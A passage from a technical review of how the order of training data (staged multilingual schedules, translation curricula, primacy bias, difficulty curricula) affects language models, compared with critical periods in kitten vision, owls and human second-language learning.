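Choi and colleagues then studied language modelling with the five mC4 languages described earlier, using a 13-billion-parameter network that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. The staged model trained first on English and then on all five languages, with temperature sampling at T = 3.33. The fixed-mixture model sampled all five languages at the same temperature from the start.

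They lacked the resources to map a full Pareto front for five languages, so they compared the staged run with a single fixed mixture whose temperature they had tuned. They did not retune the temperature for the staged model, which, if anything, favours the fixed mixture. They also tried UniMax, which caps repetition, and it did no better than T = 3.33 on these languages.

The staged model had the lowest loss in four of the five languages. The improvement was large in Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic and slight in English, while Hindi did not benefit. Restarting the fixed mixture helped this time, so the reset accounts for part of the improvement, but the staged model was still better on the three low-resource languages.

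Overfitting is again a likely cause. Choi and colleagues report that the fixed-mixture model began to overfit on the low-resource languages long before it finished learning English.

They also varied the length of the first stage, using a smaller version of the model and a fixed total of 500,000 steps. A longer English stage gave better results in Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic, even though it left fewer steps to learn them. Hindi got worse, because it had enough text to benefit from more training. English also got worse, because the reset temporarily undoes some of what the model has learned and a shorter second stage gives it less time to recover.

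In the translation experiments, they kept the second stage the same length and let total training grow. Lengthening the first stage, on French, then improved the whole trade-off curve. They advise keeping the first stage fairly short when the training budget is tight and otherwise making it as long as possible. A fixed mixture cannot benefit from extra training in the same way, because every additional step adds more repetition of the scarce data.

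These results count against a critical period for the late languages, at least over the lengths that Choi and colleagues tested. A longer English stage helped with learning Gaelic, whereas it should have made Gaelic harder to learn if English training gradually reduced the ability to learn later languages. The benefit may depend on the learning-rate reset, since every staged run had one.

Changing the mixture gradually was less successful. In preliminary translation experiments, Choi and colleagues slowly raised the share of the low-resource language during a single run. With the usual cosine schedule, the learning rate was so low by the time this share was high that the network learned little of the language. A schedule that decayed more slowly fixed this but gave worse results overall. With two separate stages, each can have its own full learning-rate schedule.

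### Introducing each translation direction just before it overfits

The Meta project faced the same problem with thousands of tasks. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes NLLB-200, a translation model for 202 languages. Meta trained it on 2,440 translation directions (English to Yoruba and Yoruba to English count as two), and most of the language pairs had fewer than a million sentence pairs. NLLB-200 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that adds a lot of capacity, which makes memorisation easier. In a companion paper, *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale, 2022), adding 64 experts to a network without dropout lowered its score for translating from English into the scarcest languages from 31.6 to 29.7.

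(The scores are chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a human one.)

Costa-jussà and colleagues and Elbayad and colleagues used a phased curriculum that decides when to introduce each direction by looking at when it overfits. In the companion paper's version, it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on every direction from the start. For each direction, record the step at which the loss on held-out text was lowest. After that point, the model is overfitting on that direction.
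2. Place evenly spaced marks between the latest and earliest of these steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, Elbayad and colleagues used five marks, from 100,000 down to 20,000.
3. Assign each direction to the group with the nearest mark.
4. Train a new model from scratch, and introduce the group with mark k exactly k steps before the end.

A direction that began to overfit after 20,000 steps therefore enters at step 80,000 and trains for 20,000. Elbayad and colleagues merged the first three groups, so directions entered at step 0, 60,000 or 80,000. The method needs a complete extra training run to find when each direction begins to overfit. It also assumes that a direction takes as long to overfit in a partly trained network as in a new one. Choi and colleagues' evidence on transfer suggests that overfitting could begin sooner in a partly trained network.

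Grouping directions by overfitting gives quite different results from grouping them by size. The smallest dataset in the companion paper is Hindi–Tamil, with about 40,000 sentence pairs. Both of its directions went into the first group, presumably because the model could learn both languages from their much larger datasets with English. The two directions of one pair can also enter training at very different times. English to Cape Verdean Creole entered at the start, while the reverse direction entered at step 80,000.

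Elbayad and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that holds back any direction with fewer than 5 million sentence pairs and introduces the smallest datasets last. They also tested the curriculum together with expert-output masking, a form of dropout for mixture-of-experts models. It selects tokens at random and ignores the output of one or both of the experts that processed each token. The table shows the average scores on 110 directions among 53 languages.

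| Model | From English, all | From English, scarcest | Into English, all | Into English, scarcest | Without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 44.3 | 32.5 | 54.4 | 47.7 | 41.9 |
| + curriculum by dataset size | 43.7 | 32.5 | 54.0 | 47.1 | 41.1 |
| + curriculum by overfitting | 44.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 47.9 | 42.2 |
| Expert-output masking | 44.7 | 33.4 | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| + curriculum by overfitting | 44.3 | 33.1 | 54.7 | 48.4 | 42.2 |

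The curriculum based on dataset size delayed 76 of the 110 directions, most of which would not have overfitted early, and improved none of the averages. The curriculum based on overfitting delayed only 24 and gave small improvements, mainly from English into the scarcest languages.

Masking alone did as well or better, and combining it with the curriculum made most of the scores slightly worse. With masking, only 15 directions overfitted early enough to be worth delaying, so the curriculum had less overfitting to prevent. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, stronger dropout could not replace staging. Part of the reason may be that they delayed Romanian until the network had learned French, and so gained from transfer, while most of the directions in the Meta experiment were present from the start.

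The curriculum did help a model that already used masking when it was trained on the full set of 2,440 language directions. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared three runs of 300,000 steps. The first included every direction throughout. The second began with the 261 directions that had more than 9 million sentence pairs and added the rest at step 200,000. The third introduced directions in four groups, based on when they overfitted, at steps 0, 170,000, 230,000 and 270,000.

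| Curriculum | Average | From English, scarcest | Into English, scarcest | From English, high-resource | Into English, high-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 39.0 | 52.5 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Two groups, by dataset size | 48.4 | 39.8 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 64.5 |
| Four groups, by overfitting | 48.5 | 39.5 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 64.2 |

Costa-jussà and colleagues think the curriculum helped here because the full dataset has many more scarce directions, which still overfit when the model uses masking. They chose the four-group version for NLLB-200, although on average it was only 0.1 points better than the simple split by size, which had failed on the smaller dataset. The four-group version was better for translating into English but worse for translating out of it. Held-out loss for individual pairs showed that the simple split introduced some pairs too early and others too late. The four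 groups reduced both problems but did not remove them, and Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that a future system could monitor overfitting during training and adjust the schedule automatically.

The last group in the third run contained 657 directions, which the model saw only in the final tenth of training. By then the learning rate had fallen to about 17% of its peak, if it followed the published schedule without a reset. Even so, scores for the scarcest languages into English were 3.1 points higher than in the run that included every direction from the start. The curriculum delays directions rather than whole languages, so this result is not strong evidence about critical periods for languages. A language that is missing in one direction may already be present in another, as Cape Verdean Creole was in the smaller experiment. Most directions in the first group, 673 of 822, were themselves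 low-resource by the project's definition.

### Later results

These findings date from 2022 and 2023, and most concern translation, where networks train on small datasets dozens or hundreds of times. Not all later pretraining results are consistent with them. For example, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* that introducing languages in stages did not improve final performance in languages other than English.

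Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, identify the same problem but propose nearly the opposite solution. Using English–French and English–Romanian data of about the same size as Choi and colleagues', they too found that a high sampling temperature makes a network overfit on Romanian before it has finished learning French. Their method, Cooldown, starts at T = 5, so that the network learns the scarce languages quickly, and then drops to T = 1, so that data in those languages hardly repeats. In translation from English into other languages, with 30,000 steps at each temperature, Cooldown raised BLEU for low-resource languages by 3.1 points over sampling in natural proportions and lowered it for high-resource languages by 0.2. Cooldown also beat Choi and colleagues' schedule in translation and in a language-modelling test with English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili, where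 the two tied only on English.

Cooldown and the high-resource-first schedule differ in order, but both give the scarce languages a large share of the training for a short period, and both avoid hundreds of passes over the same text. If most of the benefit comes from these shared features, the period could come at either end of the run. Starting late adds the benefit of transfer, which Choi and colleagues found grows with the length of the first stage. Li and colleagues' translation runs lasted only 60,000 steps in total, so their comparison may understate the benefit of a long first stage.

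## Pretraining experiments that vary the order of languages and domains

Introducing Romanian later in training helped Choi and colleagues' translation networks largely because the networks would otherwise have been trained on the same Romanian sentences hundreds of times. In ordinary pretraining, few languages have their data repeated that often, so the benefit of starting with high-resource data would have to come mainly from transfer.

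Three teams have varied the order of languages or domains in pretraining. In one experiment, models performed no worse on languages that were introduced late, and in the other two they performed worse. But the runs being compared often differed in more than order. Some included less data in the late language, and in others the learning rate had probably fallen a lot by the time that language was introduced.

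### English alone for the first quarter

Foroutan and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, trained 3-billion-parameter models under four schedules:

- **All at once:** every language from the first step.
- **English, then all:** English alone for the first 25% of training, then every language.
- **English, then pivots, then all:** English alone until 25%, English with Arabic, Chinese and Russian until 50%, then every language.
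- **Pivots, then all:** those four languages until 25%, then every language.

A pivot here is a high-resource language that may help the model learn others. The team picked these four because each uses a different script.

All four schedules ended with about the same average loss on the remaining languages. Each time new languages entered, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered. Midway through training, the model that started with English and then added the other pivots had the lowest loss on Arabic, Chinese and Russian, but its lead vanished once the remaining languages joined. (The results text labels this schedule as the one that starts with all four pivots, but the description fits the three-part schedule.)

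English ended with a lower loss when it came first, but Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the amount of English data, because English loss closely tracked the number of English tokens in each run. The three-part schedule contained the most English and had the lowest English loss. They conclude that staging changes the course of training but not the final loss on the other languages.

The learning rate can't explain the result. It stayed at its peak until the last 20% of training, and every language had entered the training data by the halfway point, so the languages added late got large updates without a learning-rate reset.

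The amounts of data complicate this result. If the multilingual stage used the same mixture in every run, as the English results suggest, then the staged runs contained 25% or 50% less text in the remaining languages, and some languages reached about the same loss with half the text. Transfer from English could explain this, but another experiment in the paper suggests that putting English first had little to do with it. When English was raised from nothing to about 40% of a mixture that stayed the same throughout training, with the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages was also roughly unchanged, even though this left less text in those languages.

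Staged training probably also had little overfitting to prevent. In the paper's 30-language mixture with 40% English, a model was trained on 672 million tokens of Swahili, less than one pass over the 4.1 billion characters of Swahili in mC4. If the schedule experiments used a similar mixture, they resemble Choi and colleagues' test with French and Chinese, where data was plentiful in both languages and staging didn't help either.

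Training on only one or four languages for up to half of the run did no visible lasting harm to the others, which is fairly reassuring on the question of critical periods. Gamayun similarly caught up in English after a mostly non-English start. The main reservation is that the reported loss is a weighted average over many languages, so a setback in one of those with the least data could easily go unnoticed.

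### Equal exposure at a small scale

Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, removed the difference in quantity. They trained models with about 110 million parameters on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in English, Dutch and Chinese. That amount of text is the limit in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition on learning language from small amounts of text. The primary language supplied between 50% and 90% of the text, and the other two shared the rest equally.

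In a mixed run, the model made ten passes over all the text, shuffled together. In the matching staged run, it first made ten passes over part of the primary language's text, then ten over a balanced set containing the rest of that text and all the text in the other two languages. With a 60/20/20 split, for example, the first stage had 40 million tokens of the primary language and the second had 20 million of each language. Both runs used the same tokeniser and covered every document ten times, so they differed only in when the model saw each text.

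Mixed training scored higher in all 15 comparisons. The three right-hand columns below show its lead, in points, in the average benchmark score across the three languages.

| Split | Other languages enter after | Estimated learning rate then | English primary | Dutch primary | Chinese primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/25/25 | 25% of training | 90% of peak | 0.12 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| 60/20/20 | 40% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
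| 70/15/15 | 55% | 46% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 80/10/10 | 70% | 23% | 3.29 | 2.66 | 1.25 |
| 90/5/5 | 85% | 6% | 1.93 | 1.81 | 3.22 |

Hwang and colleagues trained one model per setting with a single random seed, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence on their own. The staged English-primary score rises from 45.37 to 46.12 and then falls to 43.22 as the English share increases from 60% to 80%, which suggests that differences of under a point could be noise. Still, the overall direction is hard to attribute to luck, because mixed training won all 15 comparisons, which would happen only once in 32,768 tries if each comparison were a coin toss.

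Nearly all of the decline from staging was in the languages that came late. In the English-primary 80/10/10 runs, staging lowered the Dutch score from 46.59 to 40.81 and the Chinese score from 44.42 to 40.19, while the English score barely changed. At least for Dutch, the score fell because the data came at the end, not because there was little of it. The mixed model, with 10% of its text in Dutch, scored as well in Dutch as the balanced model did with a third (46.61).

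Hwang and colleagues suggest that the long first stage makes the model specialise in the primary language and that the second stage doesn't fully undo this. That may be right, but the learning rate could also explain the result. They used a cosine schedule, and the staged runs carried the optimiser and schedule states into the second stage. The paper doesn't give the length of the cosine, so the estimates in the table assume that it spans both stages and falls to zero. If so, the staged 80/10/10 runs trained on the Dutch and Chinese text at an average of 8% of the peak rate, compared with about 50% in the mixed runs. At 90/5/5, the staged average was only 2%. If the cosine instead ended with the first stage, the rate would have been near zero when training on the new languages began.

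The gaps roughly fit this explanation. They are mostly small while the estimated learning rate is above 40% of its peak, and much larger once it is below a quarter. They would also fit a window for learning new languages that closes somewhere after the middle of training. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because the learning rate falls as the switch moves later. Repeating the staged runs with a reset, or both kinds of run at a constant rate, would be a way to find out, and would take little compute because each model trained on a single GPU.

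Staging helped in the translation experiments mainly by reducing repetition, and holding the number of passes at ten also removes that benefit. So the 15 wins don't contradict Choi and colleagues.

### The primacy gap in image networks

Harwani and Zheng make the strongest case that early data does lasting harm. They call the harm primacy bias and measure it with the primacy gap. For a model with N parameters, it is

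Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [L_other(t) − L_target(t)]

where L_target(t) and L_other(t) are the losses on the target after t steps for models that started with the target data and with other data. After the first phase, both models follow the same training plan, which consists mostly of target data. In practice the team trains until the target performance appears to stop improving.

They began with small image classifiers on three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). Half of the networks spent the first 30,000 updates on images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The others started with the correct labels. All the networks then trained for another 120,000 updates, and every fourth update used a new set of randomly labelled images. The learning rate was constant, and the two tasks had separate output layers, so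 any conflict had to arise in the layers they shared.

Narrow networks that started with random labels ended up clearly less accurate on the real task. The gap shrank almost to nothing as the networks got wider. Narrow networks that started with correct labels learned the task well, so small size alone does not explain the gap. By the end, the networks had lost most of their accuracy on the original random labels, so they had not retained those labels in any obvious form.

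To see why width helps, Harwani and Zheng listed the hidden units that were most active on the random-label data at the end of the first phase, and those most active on the target data at the end of the second. They measured the overlap as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list were a random 10% of the units, the overlap would be about 5% at any width. The measured overlap generally fell as the networks got wider, and the primacy gap fell roughly along with it. A wide network seems able to learn the second task with units that the first didn't use, whereas a narrow one has to repurpose units that are already in use.

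This correlation is suggestive, but the team did not intervene on the units, for example by resetting the ones that both tasks used and checking whether the gap closed. The overlap also rises again in the largest networks for the strictest lists of active units.

The image result is fairly good evidence of persistence. The later phase was four times as long as the first, and although the networks with the better start got a third more target updates, all of the networks had plenty of time to train on small datasets. The implications for language are less clear, because memorising random labels teaches a network almost nothing it can reuse, while learning English teaches it a good deal that helps with German.

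### Does the gap appear in text?

The text experiments trained models with roughly 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on raw bytes instead of tokens. For the first half of training, each model was trained on either English or one other corpus (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, every fourth step used the other corpus and the rest used English. The English came from FineWeb, a large web collection, or from TinyStories, a set of simple stories.

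At all three sizes and with every corpus, the models that started with something other than English finished with a higher English loss. The learning rate was constant after a short warmup, so learning-rate decay can't explain this result, unlike the BabyLM one.

The trouble is the amount of English. For the largest model, the steps divide as follows. (The last row is for Exposure Therapy, a proposed remedy that adds English batches throughout training.)

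| Run | English steps | Other steps | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 75,250 | 10,750 | 87.5% |
| Other corpus first | 32,250 | 53,750 | 37.5% |
| Other corpus first, with Exposure Therapy | about 48,400 | about 37,600 | about 56% |

The English-first model trains on English for more than twice as many steps, which could lower its English loss even if the early data does no lasting harm.

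Harwani and Zheng reply that each phase was largely long enough for convergence. This is plausible for TinyStories, where the text is simple, but much less so for FineWeb. At 16,384 bytes per step, the 1-billion-parameter model is trained on about 1.4 billion bytes in its whole run, and the version that starts with another corpus gets only about half a billion bytes of English. A model of that size would normally keep improving on varied web text for far longer. Foroutan and colleagues found that English loss still depended on the number of English tokens in runs of at least 100 billion tokens.

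The experiment lacks a control that would be very useful, a new network trained from random weights on the second phase alone. If the network that began with German ended up worse in English than this control, the German training would have harmed its English. If it ended up better, the German training would have helped, but less than the same number of steps of English. Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison with French and Chinese.

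In the paper's appendix, Harwani and Zheng test several other objections, including that developers usually put English first. They reversed the order at all three sizes and report that the effect remained, with starting on English raising the final loss on code, mathematics, German or Finnish compared with starting on the target itself. This version is closest to a high-resource-first schedule. But it also reverses the imbalance, so the model that starts with English now gets less than half as much German as the model it is compared with.

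Two further checks used only the smallest model and kept English first. One shuffled the second phase instead of taking every fourth step from the earlier corpus, which made no important difference. The other removed English from the second phase altogether, which matters because continued training on English might have kept the model from adapting. None of these checks gave the compared models equal numbers of target steps.

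### Exposure Therapy

If early training reserves capacity for whatever data the model sees at that point, including a little of the late data at the start might keep some capacity free. Harwani and Zheng call this remedy Exposure Therapy. They take a fixed sample of 10% of the late corpus, which also remains in the later training data. Each step has a 30% chance of using a batch from this sample instead of the ordinary batch. The number of steps stays the same.

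In the 1-billion-parameter models, Exposure Therapy lowered the final English loss for every combination of corpora. It also lowered the aggregate loss on a test set that was half English and half the other corpus. The team takes the second result as evidence that the method uses the model's capacity better, rather than improving the loss on one corpus by worsening it on the other.

However, the replacements continue through both halves of training, so they raise the share of English steps from 37.5% to about 56%. One would expect 50% more English to lower the English loss. The aggregate result has a similar explanation, because Exposure Therapy also brings the training mixture closer to the equal split of the test set. Models that started with English had 87.5% English steps, the furthest from an equal split, and generally had the worst aggregate loss. Those that started with the other corpus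 were closer and did better, and those with Exposure Therapy were closest and did best. Training a model on a constant mixture with 56% English would test whether the method does anything that ordinary mixing doesn't.

The run without English in the second phase best supports Harwani and Zheng's case. In that run, Exposure Therapy gave the late corpus 30% more steps, but this hardly changed the loss on code or mathematics, so extra steps don't automatically lower the loss in these experiments. The small models may have been close to convergence on those corpora, or the English they gave up may have helped with code and mathematics almost as much as the extra steps did. German and Finnish still improved. Harwani and Zheng think this is because those languages share less with English, but the two languages may also have needed more text.

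In separate tests on text classification, smaller models needed more exposure to reach 90% of the accuracy of a model that started with the target. The most constrained models needed an exposure rate of 20% to 30%. Including a small share of each scarce language from the start is therefore a reasonable precaution for developers, provided the data doesn't repeat too often. The experiments don't establish that this data helps because it comes early.

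### Do early gains from easy text last?

*Beyond Random Sampling* tests the opposite possibility, that a good start has lasting benefits. The study covers more than 200 models trained on English text, and orders the text by difficulty instead of by language. Earlier, Campos (2021) tried a range of linguistically motivated orderings in *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling* and found no compelling evidence that they improved training.

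Strict sorting mostly gave the half-billion-parameter models only an early lead, but the advantage lasted longer when texts were sorted by vocabulary diversity or by length. Sorting by another model's perplexity gave a strong start followed by a late drop, probably because the documents with the highest perplexity are often just noisy and strict sorting puts them last.

A final score after strict sorting therefore combines the effect of a helpful start with that of a possibly harmful finish. To separate them, the study uses the sorted text as a warm-up, training the model on 10 billion sorted tokens and then on another 10 billion in random order. The baseline gets the same new text. The model that began with text sorted by vocabulary diversity finished 2.6% ahead of the baseline, or 3.5% ahead when the second stage started from its best checkpoint instead of its last. In a longer test, the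 lead was still about 3.1% at 100 billion tokens.

The learning rate was fixed, so larger early updates can't explain this. The 2.6% figure is a fairer comparison than the 100-billion-token test, because both models had seen the same text by then. The 100-billion-token test started from the best checkpoint, which the team had picked for its benchmark scores and which hadn't been trained on the hardest documents. Skipping hard text helps even without sorting, since when the team shuffled the data from before that checkpoint and trained on it again, the model beat the ordinary baseline, though not the model that saw the data in sorted order.

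The study repeated six of its strongest settings and got consistent results, but it did not repeat the warm-up runs. Gains were similar in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, at 2% to 3.2%, so they are less likely to be due to chance. If these gains hold up, the order of early data can matter long afterwards. That would not show that the start of training is a critical period, because nobody tested the same stretch of sorted data in the middle of a run.

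### What could reconcile the results

The three experiments on languages and domains look less contradictory side by side.

| | Foroutan and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues | Harwani and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 110 million | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Training text | at least 100 billion tokens | 100 million tokens, ten passes | 0.3 to 1.4 billion bytes |
| Learning rate when late data enters | peak | reduced, often heavily | peak |
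| Late data compared with the other run | probably 25–50% less | the same | 57% less |
| Final result on late data | about equal | worse | worse |

The learning rate is the best candidate explanation for the BabyLM result. The mixed runs introduced Dutch and Chinese as early as possible under a decaying rate, and *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* also found that earlier mixing worked better when the rate decayed.

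With a constant learning rate, models in the same experiments did best when all the mathematics came at the end, perhaps because less training then followed to erode what they had learned. At equal exposure, this is the reverse of a primacy gap, but it doesn't rule out an early window, because every schedule in the main experiments started from a model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text.

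*Index SLM Technical Report* fits the same account. Three learning-rate schedules ended at essentially the same loss when the data mixture stayed fixed. The choice of schedule mattered more when the mixture changed near the end of training.

A high learning rate can't explain why Harwani and Zheng's results differ from those of Foroutan and colleagues, since both introduced late data at the peak rate. The length of training explains the difference better than capacity does. A model that has seen only half a billion bytes of English still has a lot to gain from more, and a deficit of the same proportion matters less after tens of billions of tokens. Harwani and Zheng would point to capacity, because their models are small relative to their data and a larger model has spare units. But the EPFL models had far more data for their size, with more than 30 tokens per parameter, while the largest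 byte-level model saw about 1.4 bytes per parameter. If a shortage of capacity caused the gap Harwani and Zheng found, the gap should have been larger at EPFL.

Optimiser settings may also contribute. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* reports that the best position for special data depends on a timescale set jointly by the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Harwani and Zheng used no weight decay, so early data may have influenced the weights for longer in their byte-level models than in the other two teams' models, which used a standard value of 0.1.

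None of this shows that the primacy gap is zero in language models. Harwani and Zheng attribute it partly to lost plasticity, which other researchers have measured directly in long training runs. To test their claim, a team would need to hold the learning rate constant until all the data has been introduced, give every run the same number of examples in each language, and train a newly initialized network from the switch onward. The smallest byte-level models train for only 18,000 steps, so the experiment would need only modest compute.

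## Critical periods in animals and people

In experiments on data order in language models, the effect of timing is often hard to separate from the effects of the amount of data and the learning rate. Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s and found ways around it, so their work shows what strong evidence for a critical period looks like. Research on human language is closer to the case of adding Gaelic to an English model, but its evidence is weaker because researchers cannot randomly assign children to start a language late.

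### Kittens with one eye closed

*The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel's Nobel lecture (1981), describes experiments that he and David Hubel began in the early 1960s. They sewed one eyelid of young kittens shut for the first three months of life. The lid let through about a third of the light but no shapes, much like a cataract. When they opened the eye, the kitten was blind in it, although the eye was healthy. The change was in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, where most cells now responded only to the eye that had stayed open.

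Wiesel and Hubel (1965), in *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens*, tested whether normal vision could undo the damage. They gave seven kittens 3 to 18 months to recover. After three months, one kitten could sometimes follow a large object for a few seconds but still walked into things. Another, given 18 months, improved little after the first three or four. They also closed the good eye in four of the kittens to force them to use the other one, but this did not help. In one of those four, 45 of 54 cells still responded only to the originally open eye, even after three months with that eye closed.

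An adult cat can have one eye closed for just as long and show no such change. In kittens, according to *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, the vulnerability starts suddenly around the fourth week of life, is high between the sixth and eighth weeks, and is gone after the third month. Wiesel's comparison of eye closures at different ages shows that monkeys lose it more slowly.

| Age when the eye closed | Length of closure | Effect on the visual cortex |
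|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | Most cells respond only to the open eye |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | Strong shift towards the open eye, but smaller |
| 1 year | 1 year | Moderate shift |
| 6 years (adult) | 18 months | No obvious change |

The amount of deprivation needed also grows with age. In a monkey under six weeks old, a few days are enough. Over the following months it takes several weeks, and in the second year it takes months. One monkey had an eye closed for only nine days, from day 21 to day 30, and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained the use of the eye, but that eye saw at best half as sharply as the other, which still dominated the cortex.

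In 1965, Wiesel and Hubel thought the kittens might have recovered poorly because lost connections could not re-form properly, or because the kittens were too old when the eye was opened. Later experiments on monkeys suggest that age was the reason. When Wiesel and his colleagues opened the closed eye and closed the other at three or six weeks, nearly all the cells switched to responding to the eye that had been closed first. The same swap at one year had no effect, even after another two and a half years.

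### Why closing both eyes does less harm

*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that after at least a month with only one eye closed, more than 98% of cells did not respond to that eye. After three months with both eyes closed, 73% of cells still responded and 41% responded normally, which suggests that lack of vision alone does not cause the damage.

Wiesel and Hubel concluded that the two eyes compete for cells. A closed eye loses most of its connections when the other eye is active, but faces little competition when both are closed. Two other results support this. When researchers covered the eyes alternately, so that both got plenty of vision but never at the same time, nearly all the cells ended up responding to only one eye. Closing an eye after several months of normal vision usually causes a marked defect, but it had little effect in kittens whose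 other eye was already weak.

The harm is smaller in the brain's connections, but not in how well the animal sees. The one kitten that had both eyes closed, and then one opened for more than a year, recovered as slowly and poorly as the rest.

A high-resource-first schedule looks more like closing one of an animal's eyes than closing both, because the network spends the first stage learning from a competing source. Harwani and Zheng's narrow image networks, which had to reuse hidden units already committed to other data, may show similar competition.

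### What opens and closes the window

A critical period lasts longer, though not forever, when the relevant input is missing. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, notes that in kittens reared in the dark, the cortex can still shift towards one eye at a much later age than in kittens reared in the light with one or both lids closed. Songbirds that hear no song can likewise memorise one much later than birds that have heard an abnormal song. In *Critical period regulation* (2004), the neuroscientist Takao Hensch lists regulation by experience, "not simply age", among the general principles of critical periods.

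The standard cellular explanation centres on inhibition, in which some neurons quiet others by releasing a chemical called GABA. In mice that lack one of the enzymes for making GABA, closing one eye does not shift the brain's responses toward the other eye, but drugs that strengthen GABA's action restore the shift. *Visual Cortex Plasticity* describes two thresholds of inhibition, with the critical period opening at the first and closing at the second. The period ends early in mice with extra BDNF, a growth factor that speeds up the maturation of inhibition.

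This account can also explain the results from the kittens reared in the dark. According to *GABA through the Ages*, inhibition in the visual cortex triples in strength before and during the critical period, and rearing an animal in the dark prevents this increase and delays the critical period. The timing of the period therefore depends partly on experience.

Other changes then limit plasticity. A mesh of molecules called a perineuronal net forms around inhibitory neurons known as parvalbumin cells. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* reports that breaking down these nets in adult animals reopens the plastic period. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, review two other methods that work in mice. Transplanting immature parvalbumin cells into an adult's visual cortex opens a new plastic period about 34 days later, when the cells reach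 the age at which an animal's own cells are thought to open the first one. Removing a receptor called NgR1 from cells in one layer of the cortex keeps adult plasticity at juvenile levels. Adult cortex can evidently still change, and its stability depends on mechanisms that researchers can remove.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg dispute the first half of the standard account. They argue that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, and that the apparent delay comes from how researchers measure the effect. Early on, the cortex on each side of the brain responds almost entirely to the opposite eye. Closing that eye during the first week also stunts the connections of the eye on the same side, even though that eye can see. The balance between the eyes therefore barely changes, so a measure based on it misses the harm. They also cite recordings in which excitation and inhibition are already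 balanced when the eyes open. In their view, inhibition makes changes permanent rather than starting them. They accept that the window closes, which is the part of the account that matters for a language introduced late.

### Critical and sensitive periods

Knudsen treats critical periods as the sensitive periods whose effects later experience cannot reverse. The kitten's visual cortex has a critical period.

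Barn owls have a sensitive period rather than a critical one. An owl locates prey by sound, using a map in its midbrain that it calibrates in youth with the help of vision. If researchers alter a young owl's hearing or vision, it develops an abnormal map. Once its hearing and vision are restored, it can still acquire a normal map as an adult, but only in a rich environment, not in an individual cage. Researchers who tested only caged owls would have wrongly concluded that the period was critical. A low learning rate late in a language model's training could mislead researchers in the same way.

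Owls that learn a second map when young can return to it as adults, which makes it more plausible that including some scarce data early in training would act as a safeguard. Harwani and Zheng's Exposure Therapy relies on a similar idea.

Knudsen also warns that behaviour can hide permanent changes, because later stages of processing compensate for earlier ones. Children who never develop stereoscopic vision can still judge depth well from other cues, and only a specific test reveals what they lack. A language model's benchmark score might similarly recover even though a permanent change remains.

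### Starting a second language late

Johnson and Newport (1989), in *Critical Period Effects in Second Language Learning*, reported the classic evidence for a critical period in grammar. They tested 69 people, 46 of them Chinese or Korean speakers who had moved to the United States at different ages. Among those who arrived before about age 16, later arrivals had much lower grammar scores (a correlation of −0.87 between age of arrival and score). Among those who arrived after that age, the correlation was only −0.16. Scores seemed to decline with age of arrival through childhood and then level off.

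Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, identify small sample size as one problem with such studies. When they drew random samples of 69 from their own far larger dataset, the age at which learners first fell short of native speakers varied from sample to sample across almost the whole possible range. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, had already reanalysed two other datasets and found that the predicted age patterns did not hold reliably across languages.

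The other problem is that a learner's final level does not show when the ability to learn declines. Suppose grammar takes ten years to master and the ability to learn it collapses at 15. Someone who starts at six has only nine years to learn it, so final scores are lower for people who start after five, even though the ability lasts until 15. Similarly, in staged training, a language introduced late may finish with a higher loss because the network has become less plastic, or because the run ended too soon.

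To separate the two, Hartshorne and colleagues put a grammar quiz online and analysed results from 669,498 people. They modelled proficiency as

g = 1 − exp(−E × R)

where R is the person's learning rate, added up over all the years since they first met English, and E allows for how much English they hear. The learning rate stays constant up to some age and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The best fit put the start of the decline at 17.4 years and explained 89% of the variance. A model with no decline explained 66%. People who started by the age of 10 to 12 still reached about the same level as those who had grown up with English and another language. Those who started later ran out of time, since full mastery takes around 30 years.

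Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, added participants, bringing the total to 1,131,401, and allowed the curve to take more shapes. Their four estimates of the age at which the decline begins ranged from 17.9 to 18.3 years, with confidence intervals running from about 17 to 19.4.

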